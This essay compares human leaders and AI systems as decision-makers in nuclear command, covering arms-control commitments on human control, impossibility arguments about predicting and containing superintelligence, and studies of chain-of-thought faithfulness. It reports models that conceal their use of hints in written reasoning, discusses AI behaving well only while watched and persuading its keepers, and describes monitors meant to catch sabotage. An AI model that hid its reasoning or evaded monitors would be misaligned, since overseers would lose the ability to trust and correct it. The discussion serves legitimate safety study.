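# Are advanced AI systems less predictable than human leaders? Human and machine reliability in high-stakes command

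## What is being compared, and what each side claims

High-stakes command is authority over decisions whose errors may be catastrophic and irreversible. The clearest case is the use of nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, and in the three with the largest arsenals (Russia, the United States and China), the national leader holds the power to order their use. So far, only people have held that power, but artificial intelligence (AI) makes it possible to give it to a machine. Armed forces already use software to process warnings and suggest targets, and a language model (an AI system trained on text that can produce text and, when connected to tools, take actions) can read a briefing on a crisis and recommend a response.

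Would an advanced AI system be less predictable than a human leader, and would that make it less reliable? A decision-maker is predictable to the extent that an informed observer can forecast what it will do. It is reliable to the extent that it dependably does what it is meant to do, across repetitions, changed conditions and rare events. The two are easily confused, but a commander can be thoroughly predictable and still be very bad at the job.

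The AI half of the comparison also covers both today's systems and superintelligence, a hypothetical system more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers can run today's systems through the same crisis a thousand times and count what happens, but claims about superintelligence rest on argument and extrapolation because there is none to test. Official language now blurs the difference. In September 2026 the White House announced that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. An American official who talks about SI in military decisions may well mean software that already exists.

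### The two arguments

The first argument, the capability argument, holds that a superintelligence would be harder to predict and restrain than a human leader. People can predict a leader to some extent because they are human too. They know fear, vanity and fatigue from experience, and they can study years of the leader's speeches and decisions. Leaders also sleep, cannot copy themselves, and work through staff who may refuse orders, all of which helps others restrain them. A superintelligence might have none of these limits. Its reasoning could involve steps that nobody can check in time, and its plans could include moves that no human opponent has thought of. If its aims differed from the ones its makers intended, it would have a reason to behave well while people were watching. Restraining it would then get harder as it became more capable, just as guards would usually struggle to hold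 a prisoner much cleverer than they are.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" with a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Wang was writing about society at large, and what people can imagine is weak evidence, so his claim needs a theory to support it. That theory does not have to show that the machine is erratic, because a system could be perfectly orderly inside and still be unpredictable to every observer.

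The track-record argument starts with the leaders who have controlled nuclear weapons. Yuri Andropov led the Soviet Union through his last months from a hospital bed, with failed kidneys. Boris Yeltsin drank heavily, and handed nuclear control to his prime minister during a heart operation. American leaders of the 1950s believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour, and neither gap existed. Yet no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The strong form of the argument is that command systems have always had to work with unpredictable people, and that staff, procedure and fear of retaliation have kept that unpredictability in check, not that leaders are safe. On this view, showing that an AI system is hard to predict doesn't prove that it is worse than human leaders. A defender can add that engineers can test software on ten thousand versions of the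 same crisis, which nobody can do with a president.

Both arguments could be sound, since human leaders could be unpredictable and a superintelligence even more so. The disagreement then comes down to two questions. The first is how far the absence of nuclear use shows that human command is reliable, given the near misses (events that could have led to nuclear use but did not). The second is whether safeguards that can handle a confused elderly leader could also handle a system that can outthink the people who run those safeguards.

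The political scientist Peter Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks much of this worry concerns a handover that will not happen. He argues that leaders, especially autocrats, do not give away the most important decision of their lives. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces, which found no projects on nuclear decisions. He fears instead that AI makes people more likely to choose nuclear war by cutting the time they have to decide, giving them false information and driving an arms race. His argument is a useful corrective to film plots, but it relies heavily on leaders' self-regard, and a president can keep the decision in name while still depending on a machine's summary when eight minutes remain.

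### Action, result and failure

"Unpredictable" can refer to the next action, to the result, or to when and how failure comes. Chess shows that the next action and the result can differ in predictability. A club player rated 2000 on the Elo scale of chess strength will often fail to guess the next move of a grandmaster rated 2800, but he can forecast the result very well. Under the Elo formula, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the gap in ratings. A gap of 800 points gives 1/101, or about one point in a hundred games. When the same player faces an equal from his own club, he may foresee every move of a memorised opening and still have no idea who will win.

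The ratings don't predict which of the hundred games the grandmaster will fail to win, or how. With a human opponent, the club player can make a decent guess that failure will come late in the session, when the opponent is short of time or perhaps has a cold. Chess programs fail under other conditions. For years, engines far stronger than any grandmaster could keep reporting a winning advantage in a "fortress", a drawn position in which the weaker side seals the board so that extra pieces cannot break in. Watching an engine beat people would not have revealed this weakness, but a player who knew about fortresses could steer for one.

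A skilled chess player's results are predictable because the rules fix the player's aim. Forecasting the result of a superintelligence's decisions, even when its individual actions are surprising, also requires knowing what it is trying to achieve. Without that knowledge, we can predict only that a more skilled system is more likely to achieve its aim, whatever that is.

Most discussion of unpredictable leaders is about whether a leader will take a particular action. Safeguards depend more on predicting failures, because their designers can only guard against the failures they expect.

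### The parts of reliability

Reliability also has several parts. Consistency is making the same decision when the same case recurs. Robustness is maintaining performance when conditions or wording change, as when the same missile tracks arrive in a new report format. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the decision-maker is right. If an officer dismisses a hundred alarms as false, each with 90% confidence, about ninety should turn out to be false. Severity is how bad the failures are.

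A decision-maker can have one of these without the rest. A duty officer who dismisses every alarm is perfectly consistent, and is right except when an attack is real. Calibration is especially hard to assess in this field because no officer has ever had a real nuclear missile attack to judge. Researchers can use the record to test officers' confidence that an alarm is false, but not their confidence that an attack is real. Designers of AI systems have a similar problem because, as Singer points out, there is no training data from nuclear wars. Average error rates also don't reflect how severe each error is. A commander who needlessly scrambles bombers twenty times a year makes two thousand errors in a century, but does far less harm than one who needlessly launches nuclear missiles once.

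Statisticians divide error differently, into bias, which repeats in the same direction, and variance, which scatters from one attempt to the next. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy has bias, while one that reads three kilos high, then two low, then one low has variance. Averaging ten readings reduces the second scale's error but doesn't help with the first's. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance, and averaging *n* independent readings divides only the variance by *n*.

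Two imaginary commanders each judge 10,000 alarms, all of them false, and make an error whenever they mistake one for an attack. Commander A errs at random in 1% of cases. Commander B errs only on one recognisable pattern, such as a satellite warning that arrives while a particular radar is silent, but does so every time it occurs. That pattern makes up 1% of alarms, so each commander makes about 100 errors and they would get the same score.

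Suppose the rules require each to judge every alarm twice and to report an attack only if both judgments agree. A's chance of erring twice on the same alarm is 0.01 × 0.01, so A's 100 errors fall to about one. B's errors stay at 100, even after fifty repetitions. A's improvement depends on the two judgments being independent. If A errs because of a bad night's sleep, A is still tired when making the second judgment. If each error has a 50% chance of recurring, about 50 of the 100 remain.

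An enemy could exploit B's errors but not A's, because nothing identifies in advance the alarms that A will get wrong. A third party that wanted two rivals at war could learn B's pattern and reproduce it, and B's error rate that night would be 100%. If B instead dismissed real attacks that showed the pattern, an attacker would make a first strike match it. Singer counts resistance to such manipulation, called adversarial robustness, among the conditions an AI system would have to meet before anyone trusted it with nuclear decisions. Engineers have found it very hard to achieve.

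B has one advantage. Its own side can also search for the pattern and, after finding it, send those alarms to somebody else, which removes all 100 errors at once. A's errors can't be fixed this way. The comparison therefore depends largely on who finds the flaw first and how many copies of B are on duty. If every post runs the same software, a second opinion from another post won't catch the error, because that copy has the same flaw. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate safeguards fail for one shared reason.

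People and language models both give different answers to the same question, and both have shared blind spots, so only measurement can show whether A describes people and B describes machines.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear command has four steps: warning, assessment, decision and transmission. In the warning step, satellites detect the heat of a launch and radars track what follows. In assessment, officers judge whether the tracks are real and what they mean. The leader then decides how to respond. In transmission, the coded order goes to the crews who fire the weapons, and they check that it is authentic. Singer puts the time traditionally available to verify an incoming strike and weigh a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes. Boost-glide weapons cut this to less than 10 minutes because they manoeuvre around sensors and come much closer before anyone detects them.

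In the United States, the president alone may order a nuclear launch. The order doesn't need approval from Congress or the secretary of defense, and officers carry it out after confirming that it comes from the president. Russia's published doctrine also reserves the decision to its president. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff carry briefcases linked to the same command network, but outside analysts disagree about whether the president needs either of them. Russia also inherited Perimeter, the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, which was designed to get a retaliatory order out even if a strike had killed the leadership. In China, according to Singer, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the general secretary of the Communist Party, has the authority to order a launch.

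AI is entering this chain at the warning stage, well before the decision. Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems are already semi-automated, though human operators still interpret the incoming data. She describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other proposals would compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with known ones, or look for odd sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument. Catching broken instruments matters because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. Agahi cautions that software may be good at detecting a launch but still lack the political and military context an officer needs to judge whether the launch is a threat.

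Some of the people who wrote American policy wanted AI in these early steps. In *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast conversation, Chris McGuire, once the State Department's lead expert on nuclear arms control with Russia, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" (nuclear command, control and communications) "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to greatly benefit early warning, but says the decision itself must stay with the president. The president would then be deciding based partly on information produced by software. If the warning software had a flaw like Commander B's, the resulting errors would be presented to the president as fact.

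### The rules on AI and launch decisions

McGuire recalls that when he proposed this line inside the White House in mid-2021, Pentagon officials found the idea odd. It went into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, as a promise to keep "a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. On its face, the word "informing" extends the promise to assessment as well as decision. Britain and France adopted versions of the commitment later that year, according to Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control director on the National Security Council who took part in the same ChinaTalk conversation.

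China joined in a narrower form when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement covers the decision but not warning or assessment, and it has no means of verification. Singer calls it an agreement that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch. Vaddi, who worked on American nuclear diplomacy at the time, is more cautious. He counts the same sentence in two readouts as a win but "wouldn't call it an agreement".

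Congress acted a month later, in the annual defence authorization act (NDAA) for fiscal 2025. The relevant provision, *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, contains no prohibition and no penalty, though people often describe it as stronger than it is. In a non-binding "sense of Congress", legislators welcomed AI for early warning, secure communications and planning, and urged care that it not expose critical strategic assets. They also included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". That principle applies to carrying out a presidential decision, not to how the president reaches it or on whose advice.

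In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization act that would bar AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee did not take up Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting as well. The act had not passed by mid-November, and its future was uncertain after the midterm elections, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

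The latest change is diplomatic. Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The reported agreement is broader than the Lima sentence because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons, but it is also weaker, since "involved" could describe a commander who weighs the evidence or a clerk who presses a button. VOA found that no written statement from the talks includes it. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Kitsch Liao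 of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also signed a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, counts four subjects in the text, none of them AI: reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials from international courts, and nuclear war. Vaddi's account of who has promised to keep a human in the loop includes every nuclear power recognised by the Non-Proliferation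 Treaty except Russia.

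## Theory: why the choices of a more capable agent are hard to forecast

People who promise to keep a human in the loop assume that a person is safer to trust with the final decision. One of the oldest arguments for this concerns the speed of machines more than their intelligence. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made it in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He accepted that people may in principle come to understand every machine they build, but worried that a machine may finish its work long before they understand it, just as a driver may notice a wall too late to avoid hitting it.

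Wiener's example was a checkers program that learned from past games. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces won or lost and how freely the remaining pieces could move, and played the move with the highest score. It then reviewed the record of earlier games and adjusted the weights to favour whatever had tended to win. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the factors but still could not foresee its tactics. It was clumsy at finishing off a won game because it used one strategy at every stage. So even in 1960 the program's moves were hard to forecast, though somebody who knew how it worked could fairly easily forecast at least one kind of failure.

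Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, shifted the argument from speed to intelligence. The online entry *Vinge law* quotes his recollection that the editor John Campbell rejected his attempt at a story about a superhuman mind with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described fellow writers running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate past the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He called a human-like mind that merely ran faster "weakly superhuman". At a million times our speed, such a mind would get about fifteen years of thinking time out of eight minutes of warning. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind, and Vinge doubted that speed alone could produce it, since a dog's mind running for a thousand years would probably never reach a human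 insight. His argument concerns systems that nobody has built, unlike Wiener's worry, which applies to ordinary software today.

Vinge's wall is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A novelist who can't write a superhuman character's thoughts may still be able to say something about what the character will achieve. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collects several replies of this kind in *Unpredictability of AI* (2019). He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected competing superintelligences to behave in some respects as economics predicts, and thought that their makers' values would reveal a good deal about the world they would bring about. He also quotes Michael Nielsen, who pointed out that the laws of physics would still exclude some futures. These are forecasts of results and limits, and they don't make the individual moves any easier to predict.

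### Expected results without expected moves

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, distinguished the creative unpredictability of an intelligent agent from the noisy unpredictability of a random number generator. He imagined a weak chess player who estimates how likely Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, is to make each legal move in a position. A computer then picks a move at random using those probabilities. The weak player is as unsure about the computer's next move as about Kasparov's, but will beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov.

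Suppose that on each turn the weak player assigns a total probability of 2% to blunders. The computer will then blunder about once in fifty moves, so the chance of at least one blunder in a forty-move game is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. Kasparov also plays moves that the weak player thought unlikely, but he does so when they are better than they look, so his surprises hurt his opponent, while the computer's help its opponent.

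The Elo formula gives the odds of such a result, but it doesn't explain why the result can be easier to forecast than the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky describes a friend driving him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is sure they will arrive. His forecast is correct whichever route the friend takes to the airport. Similarly, if an observer sees three equally plausible moves at each of a chess champion's next ten turns, any particular sequence has a probability of one in 59,049, while the probability that the champion wins can still be 99%.

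The driver also corrects course when a road is closed, taking different turns to the same destination, whereas a rolling ball that hits an obstacle ends up somewhere else.

As in chess, the forecast depends on knowing the aim. If a friend driving Yudkowsky to the airport secretly wanted him to miss the plane, the friend would be more certain to succeed the better he drove. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work, gives an example where the aim was known: Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers had to give up predicting its exact moves to build a player better than themselves, but they knew it would steer towards winning positions because they had written the criterion it used to choose moves.

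An officer who receives a strange recommendation from an AI system in a crisis has reason to suspect an error if the system is noisy, or to suspect that he or she has missed something if the system is highly capable and has the right aim. The officer cannot tell which is the case from the recommendation alone. Chess players can judge an engine by thousands of game results, but nuclear command has no such record. A human leader's strange order raises the same problem, though aides usually have other clues, such as whether the leader has slept or has been drinking.

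### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy tries to turn this intuition into an impossibility result. By unpredictability he means that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even when they know its final goals. His proof assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
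2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The argument shows only that every human forecaster will fail to predict at least one of the agent's decisions. It doesn't follow that forecasters will fail on most decisions, or on any particular one. A beginner can predict that Kasparov will deliver checkmate when the mating move is obvious, without being able to play at his level. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the decision to launch a nuclear weapon would be unpredictable.

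The second and third steps are also open to doubt, because a prediction need not come from the predictor's own intelligence. A technician with an exact copy of a superintelligent program can run it on the same input, with the same random numbers, and see what the original will decide, without becoming any cleverer. A defender of the proof could fairly answer that the copy made the prediction, but then the result concerns unaided human thought and shows little about what an organisation with computers can find out.

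A copy needs the same input as the original to predict its choice, but in a real crisis that input arrives only when the original receives it. If the copy runs no faster than the original, its forecast comes no earlier than the act, which is Wiener's problem again. Engineers can run copies on invented crises beforehand, but these will differ from the real one in ways the engineers can't list, and a capable system might notice the difference.

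Yampolskiy concedes that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. This is a large concession, because insurers, doctors and air forces all manage risk with statistical forecasts. He presents unpredictability as a general limit on how good such predictions can be, and expects the limit to be tightest for superintelligence in unfamiliar domains. Statistical forecasts also help least with rare, catastrophic errors, which matter most in high-stakes command. If a system wrongly ordered a launch once in 10,000 alarms, a forecaster who always said "no launch" would be right 99.99% of the time but would miss every wrongful launch.

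He also suggests measuring surprise by how much an observer's beliefs change on seeing what the agent does, and offers a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence. Noughts and crosses is a counterexample. A superintelligence could do no better at it than a careful ten-year-old, who would know in advance that the game will end in a draw. The size of the gap matters only when there are moves available that the weaker side hasn't thought of.

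A program can be less capable than people overall and still surprise them with its strategies. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital about such programs, which search parts of a problem that people handle badly. This is probably the more relevant case for today's systems, and the proof does not cover it.

The argument also applies to people wherever one person is more capable than another in some field, so a mediocre analyst can't predict every decision of a brilliant general. Between equals, the proof yields no contradiction and so gives no reason to expect surprise, although equals often surprise each other. Human leaders are hard to forecast mostly for reasons that the proof leaves out, such as mood, illness, secrecy and error. Wiener noted that great commanders have also exploited their opponents' predictability. Napoleon planned his Italian campaign partly around the documented rigidity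 of the Austrian general Wurmser. An adversary may be able to forecast a human leader's failures but not his best ideas.

### What computability theory rules out

A second impossibility argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no general procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever. If such a perfect checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the result, running forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "runs forever". The checker would be wrong about that program, so no perfect checker can exist. A short essay in Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) applies the same argument to people, since anyone who could predict their own actions could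 deliberately do something else. A president who reads a forecast of his own decision can also choose differently.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply Turing's result to safety. They imagine a function, Harm(*R*, *D*), that decides for any program *R* and any input *D* whether running the program on that input will harm humans. They then build a test program in two parts. The first part runs an arbitrary program *T* on an input *I*, sealed off from the world. If that run finishes, the second part harms humans. The combined program therefore harms humans if and only if *T* halts on *I*. A perfect harm checker would also be a perfect halting checker, which Turing showed can't exist.

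The result is an instance of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

The undecidable question, then, is about all programs at once. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in the modern wording, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Imagine a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and sends a launch signal if it finds an exception. Until someone settles the conjecture, nobody can say whether the program is dangerous. Now add a line that stops the search at one million. Computers checked those numbers long ago and found no exception, so the amended program will never send the signal. The undecidability theorem still holds, but the engineer has switched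 to a program that can be proved harmless.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, makes this objection in general form. It points out that although no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, particular statements can still be proved, such as Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, engineers don't need to be able to verify every possible program, because they choose which program to build and can choose one that is easier to check.

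Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this. They assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program, because it has to deal with problems as complicated as the state of the world. They accept that formal verification, mathematically proving that a program meets its specification, works for restricted classes of programs such as train scheduling. But they think those restrictions would rule out the uses for which people want a superintelligence, like ending epidemics or poverty. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, likewise guessed that proof would stay confined to "extremely-constrained applications". CSER replies that a machine could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs, and that a system which did run them might not deserve the name superintelligence. CSER has the stronger argument about what is possible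 in principle. The two sides are closer on what engineers can manage in practice, since CSER also warns that complex systems may have unintended consequences nobody foresees.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with the "busy beaver", a very simple abstract computer that writes as many symbols as possible before it halts. They pointed out that about 40 machines with only five internal states were still unresolved, because people believed that these machines never halt but had not proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration settled every five-state machine with a computer-checked proof. Turing's result guarantees that no single method will work for machines of every size, but researchers were able to settle these particular cases after years of work on them.

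The deadline on a launch decision further limits the theorem's relevance. Whether a program will *ever* order a launch may be undecidable, but anyone can find out whether it will do so within eight minutes on a given input by running a copy for that long. Testing every input is still impractical, because a warning message of only 1,000 binary digits has about 10^301 possible versions. A proof therefore has to cover whole classes of inputs at once.

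A safeguard may also err on one side. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. A cautious checker can drop the second requirement and block every action that it cannot prove safe. No theorem rules out such a checker, and it will never let a harmful action through, but it will also block harmless or necessary ones. For a nuclear force, that could mean refusing a genuine order to retaliate. Governments would have to judge whether to accept this serious drawback, because mathematics can't settle that question.

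A proof also needs an exact statement of what it guarantees, and "does not harm humans" is not exact. Engineers can verify a statement like "the firing circuit stays open unless two officers have turned their keys" without knowing how an AI system reasons. But this guarantee covers only the circuit, which would still be working as specified if a machine's summary misled the officers into turning their keys.

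Undecidability is not a sound argument for preferring people to AI systems. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. By their reasoning, no general procedure could decide which humans will do harm either. CSER draws the sensible conclusion that people act for reasons and are hardly "unpredictable in principle". Someone might also be able to formally verify a small program that controls an AI system's access to a weapon, which no one can do for a president.

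### Chaos and missing information

Both impossibility arguments concern the agent. Chaos theory adds limits that come from the world and apply to both the predictor and the agent being predicted. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an initial error *e* doubles every day, it becomes *e* × 2^*t* after *t* days. Since 2^10 is 1,024, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten days. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses this to argue that some limits on prediction hold for any intelligence. Weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Better computers and instruments can extend that period, but uncertainty at the scale of atoms leaves a minimum error that no amount of intelligence can remove.

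They also report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Whether the whole brain does so, and whether this affects decisions, is an open question. If both are true, a superintelligence could not forecast a particular leader's choice days ahead with any confidence, and would find it harder to manipulate that leader over the long term. Software has no equivalent internal barrier to prediction. A program gives the same answer every time if it has the same input, the same random numbers and the same order of arithmetic, whereas nobody can rerun a president's decision from the same starting state. How consistent language models are in ordinary use has to be measured. But a program's input comes from a chaotic world, and no one can reproduce that input in advance.

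The averages of a chaotic system are often predictable even when single outcomes are not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next April, but the average rainfall for that month is easy to estimate. Heninger and Johnson warn that averages stop being predictable when the underlying pattern shifts, or when a system can settle into several different patterns depending on how it started. International crises seem at least as likely to be systems of this kind as ones with predictable averages, though nobody has shown this.

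Readers who replied to Heninger and Johnson raised the good objection that capable agents mostly don't need to predict chaos because they can steer around it. A skilled pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, and people who cannot forecast next month's weather can still build roofs. Chaos therefore limits what a superintelligence could foresee more than what it could bring about, as long as it can keep observing and acting. If it loses that access, its influence over a chaotic system fades. A war would give it fewer chances to correct course than a pinball table does, because the moves are irreversible and the other side is trying to interfere.

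Much unpredictability arises because the observer hasn't seen what the decision-maker has seen. Someone who doesn't know what the satellites show can't predict the result of even a simple rule like "report an attack if two satellites agree." Decision-makers also lack information, and although greater intelligence helps them use the evidence they have, it can't supply what is missing. An AI system that reasoned flawlessly from a warning screen would still not know whether the general on the other side had ordered an exercise or a strike unless something on the screen revealed it.

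### Goals and limits

Safety can do without a forecast of a system's exact next action more easily than it can do without the other forecasts that theory rules out. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, gives the example of a novice facing a powerful chess program. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but is quite safe off it, knowing that the program will not reach out and upset the table. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible forever, but this doesn't follow from unpredictable actions alone, because if every action open to a system is harmless, it doesn't matter which one it picks.

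The choices of a more capable agent are hard to forecast because it is hard to know whether a list of its available actions is complete. A system might use facts that its guards don't know, so that they would not recognise a winning strategy even if they glimpsed it. One argument for taking this seriously is that people in the tenth century could not have listed the options open to people in the twentieth, though both were equally human. Alfonseca and colleagues note that even a machine that can only answer questions might persuade its keepers to act for it. Engineers can at least list the networks and switches that today's software can reach. Such a list would give less assurance about a superintelligence, because it can also reach the people who read its output.

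Goals raise a separate problem, which Wiener described in the context of nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the launch of nuclear weapons. With no nuclear wars to learn from, they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. Its designers could have forecast the high score with confidence and still been wrong about whether it served the country.

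Observers know the usual limits of human leaders and roughly what they want, since most leaders want to survive and to have a country left to govern. This knowledge has often been wrong in detail, but it helps observers forecast results even when they cannot predict the next order. For an AI system, people have to get the equivalent knowledge from its design, training, record and inspection by researchers. As the system becomes more capable, its success at its actual goal becomes easier to forecast, but its individual moves become harder to predict. The danger therefore depends on how well people know that goal and whether the limits they have set still hold.

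## Whether an AI system can be inspected and restrained better than a human leader

People who judge a leader can start from what they know from their own lives. They know that thirty hours without sleep impairs judgment, that humiliated people often want revenge, and that frightened parents think of their children. They can also imagine themselves in the leader's position and ask what they would do. They can then correct that guess using the leader's biography, since rivals at home and intelligence services abroad have usually watched the leader for years.

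This method works badly when the leader's beliefs differ from the observer's. A leader convinced that an attack will come at dawn will do things that look mad to anyone who knows none is planned.

Asking leaders for their reasons gives only limited insight into what caused their decisions. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the experimenters asked why, nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer their reasons from general ideas about what makes a product good, as an onlooker would, instead of observing what caused their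 choice.

Ordering a strike is very different from choosing stockings, and a leader who argues with advisers for a week leaves much better evidence of his reasons than a shopper does. But a sincere leader can still be wrong about why he gave an order, and no aide can rerun the decision with one detail changed to find out.

A language model is a file of numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns input into output. Engineers can copy the file, give a thousand copies the same crisis with one detail changed, and see whether the decision changes. If they dislike the result, they can adjust the numbers by further training. They can also record everything the model computes to reach its answer. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose rested much of their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control" on advantages like these, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Steven Byrnes (2023),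 in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, welcomed the arguments but was much more pessimistic.

Researchers can see every number inside an AI system without understanding them, just as somebody with a complete map of a president's brain cells would still not know whether he meant to launch. AI systems are easier to inspect in a useful way only if researchers can use this access to predict what a system will do, which they have tested in several ways since 2025.

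### What written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. If this text is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually led to the answer, an officer could read it to see why a system had classified an alarm as real.

In April 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a test much like the one with the stockings. Its researchers asked two models multiple-choice questions and slipped in a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the hint came with a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out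 the hint was longer, on average, than reasoning that included it, so the length of an explanation was not evidence that it was complete.

The researchers also rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. Often they argued for the wrong answer instead. A commander reading such an argument would not learn what had led the model to its recommendation.

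Other models do better. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models with publicly downloadable weights, using six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced an answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending more on the model's family and training than on its size. Three ways of scoring the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. The paper also found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Some of this gap may exist because final answers are shorter, but it still matters in command, because a president with eight minutes will read the answer and not the reasoning behind it.

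How much these omissions matter depends on what an overseer needs to detect. A model can use a simple clue without writing anything down. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that dangerous plans are usually too complicated to work out without writing. METR gave models mathematics problems they could not solve unaided, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took so much working out that the models could use them only by writing out the steps. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly showed neither the steps nor any mention of the clue.

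METR then had a second model read the reasoning and judge whether the first had used a clue. The second model identified 99.3% of the cases in which the first had used one, and correctly ruled out clue use in 96.2% of the others. This is strong evidence that incomplete reasoning can still be very useful. However, using a clue is only a stand-in for plotting sabotage, and METR had to write rather unnatural prompts to get the models to use the clues.

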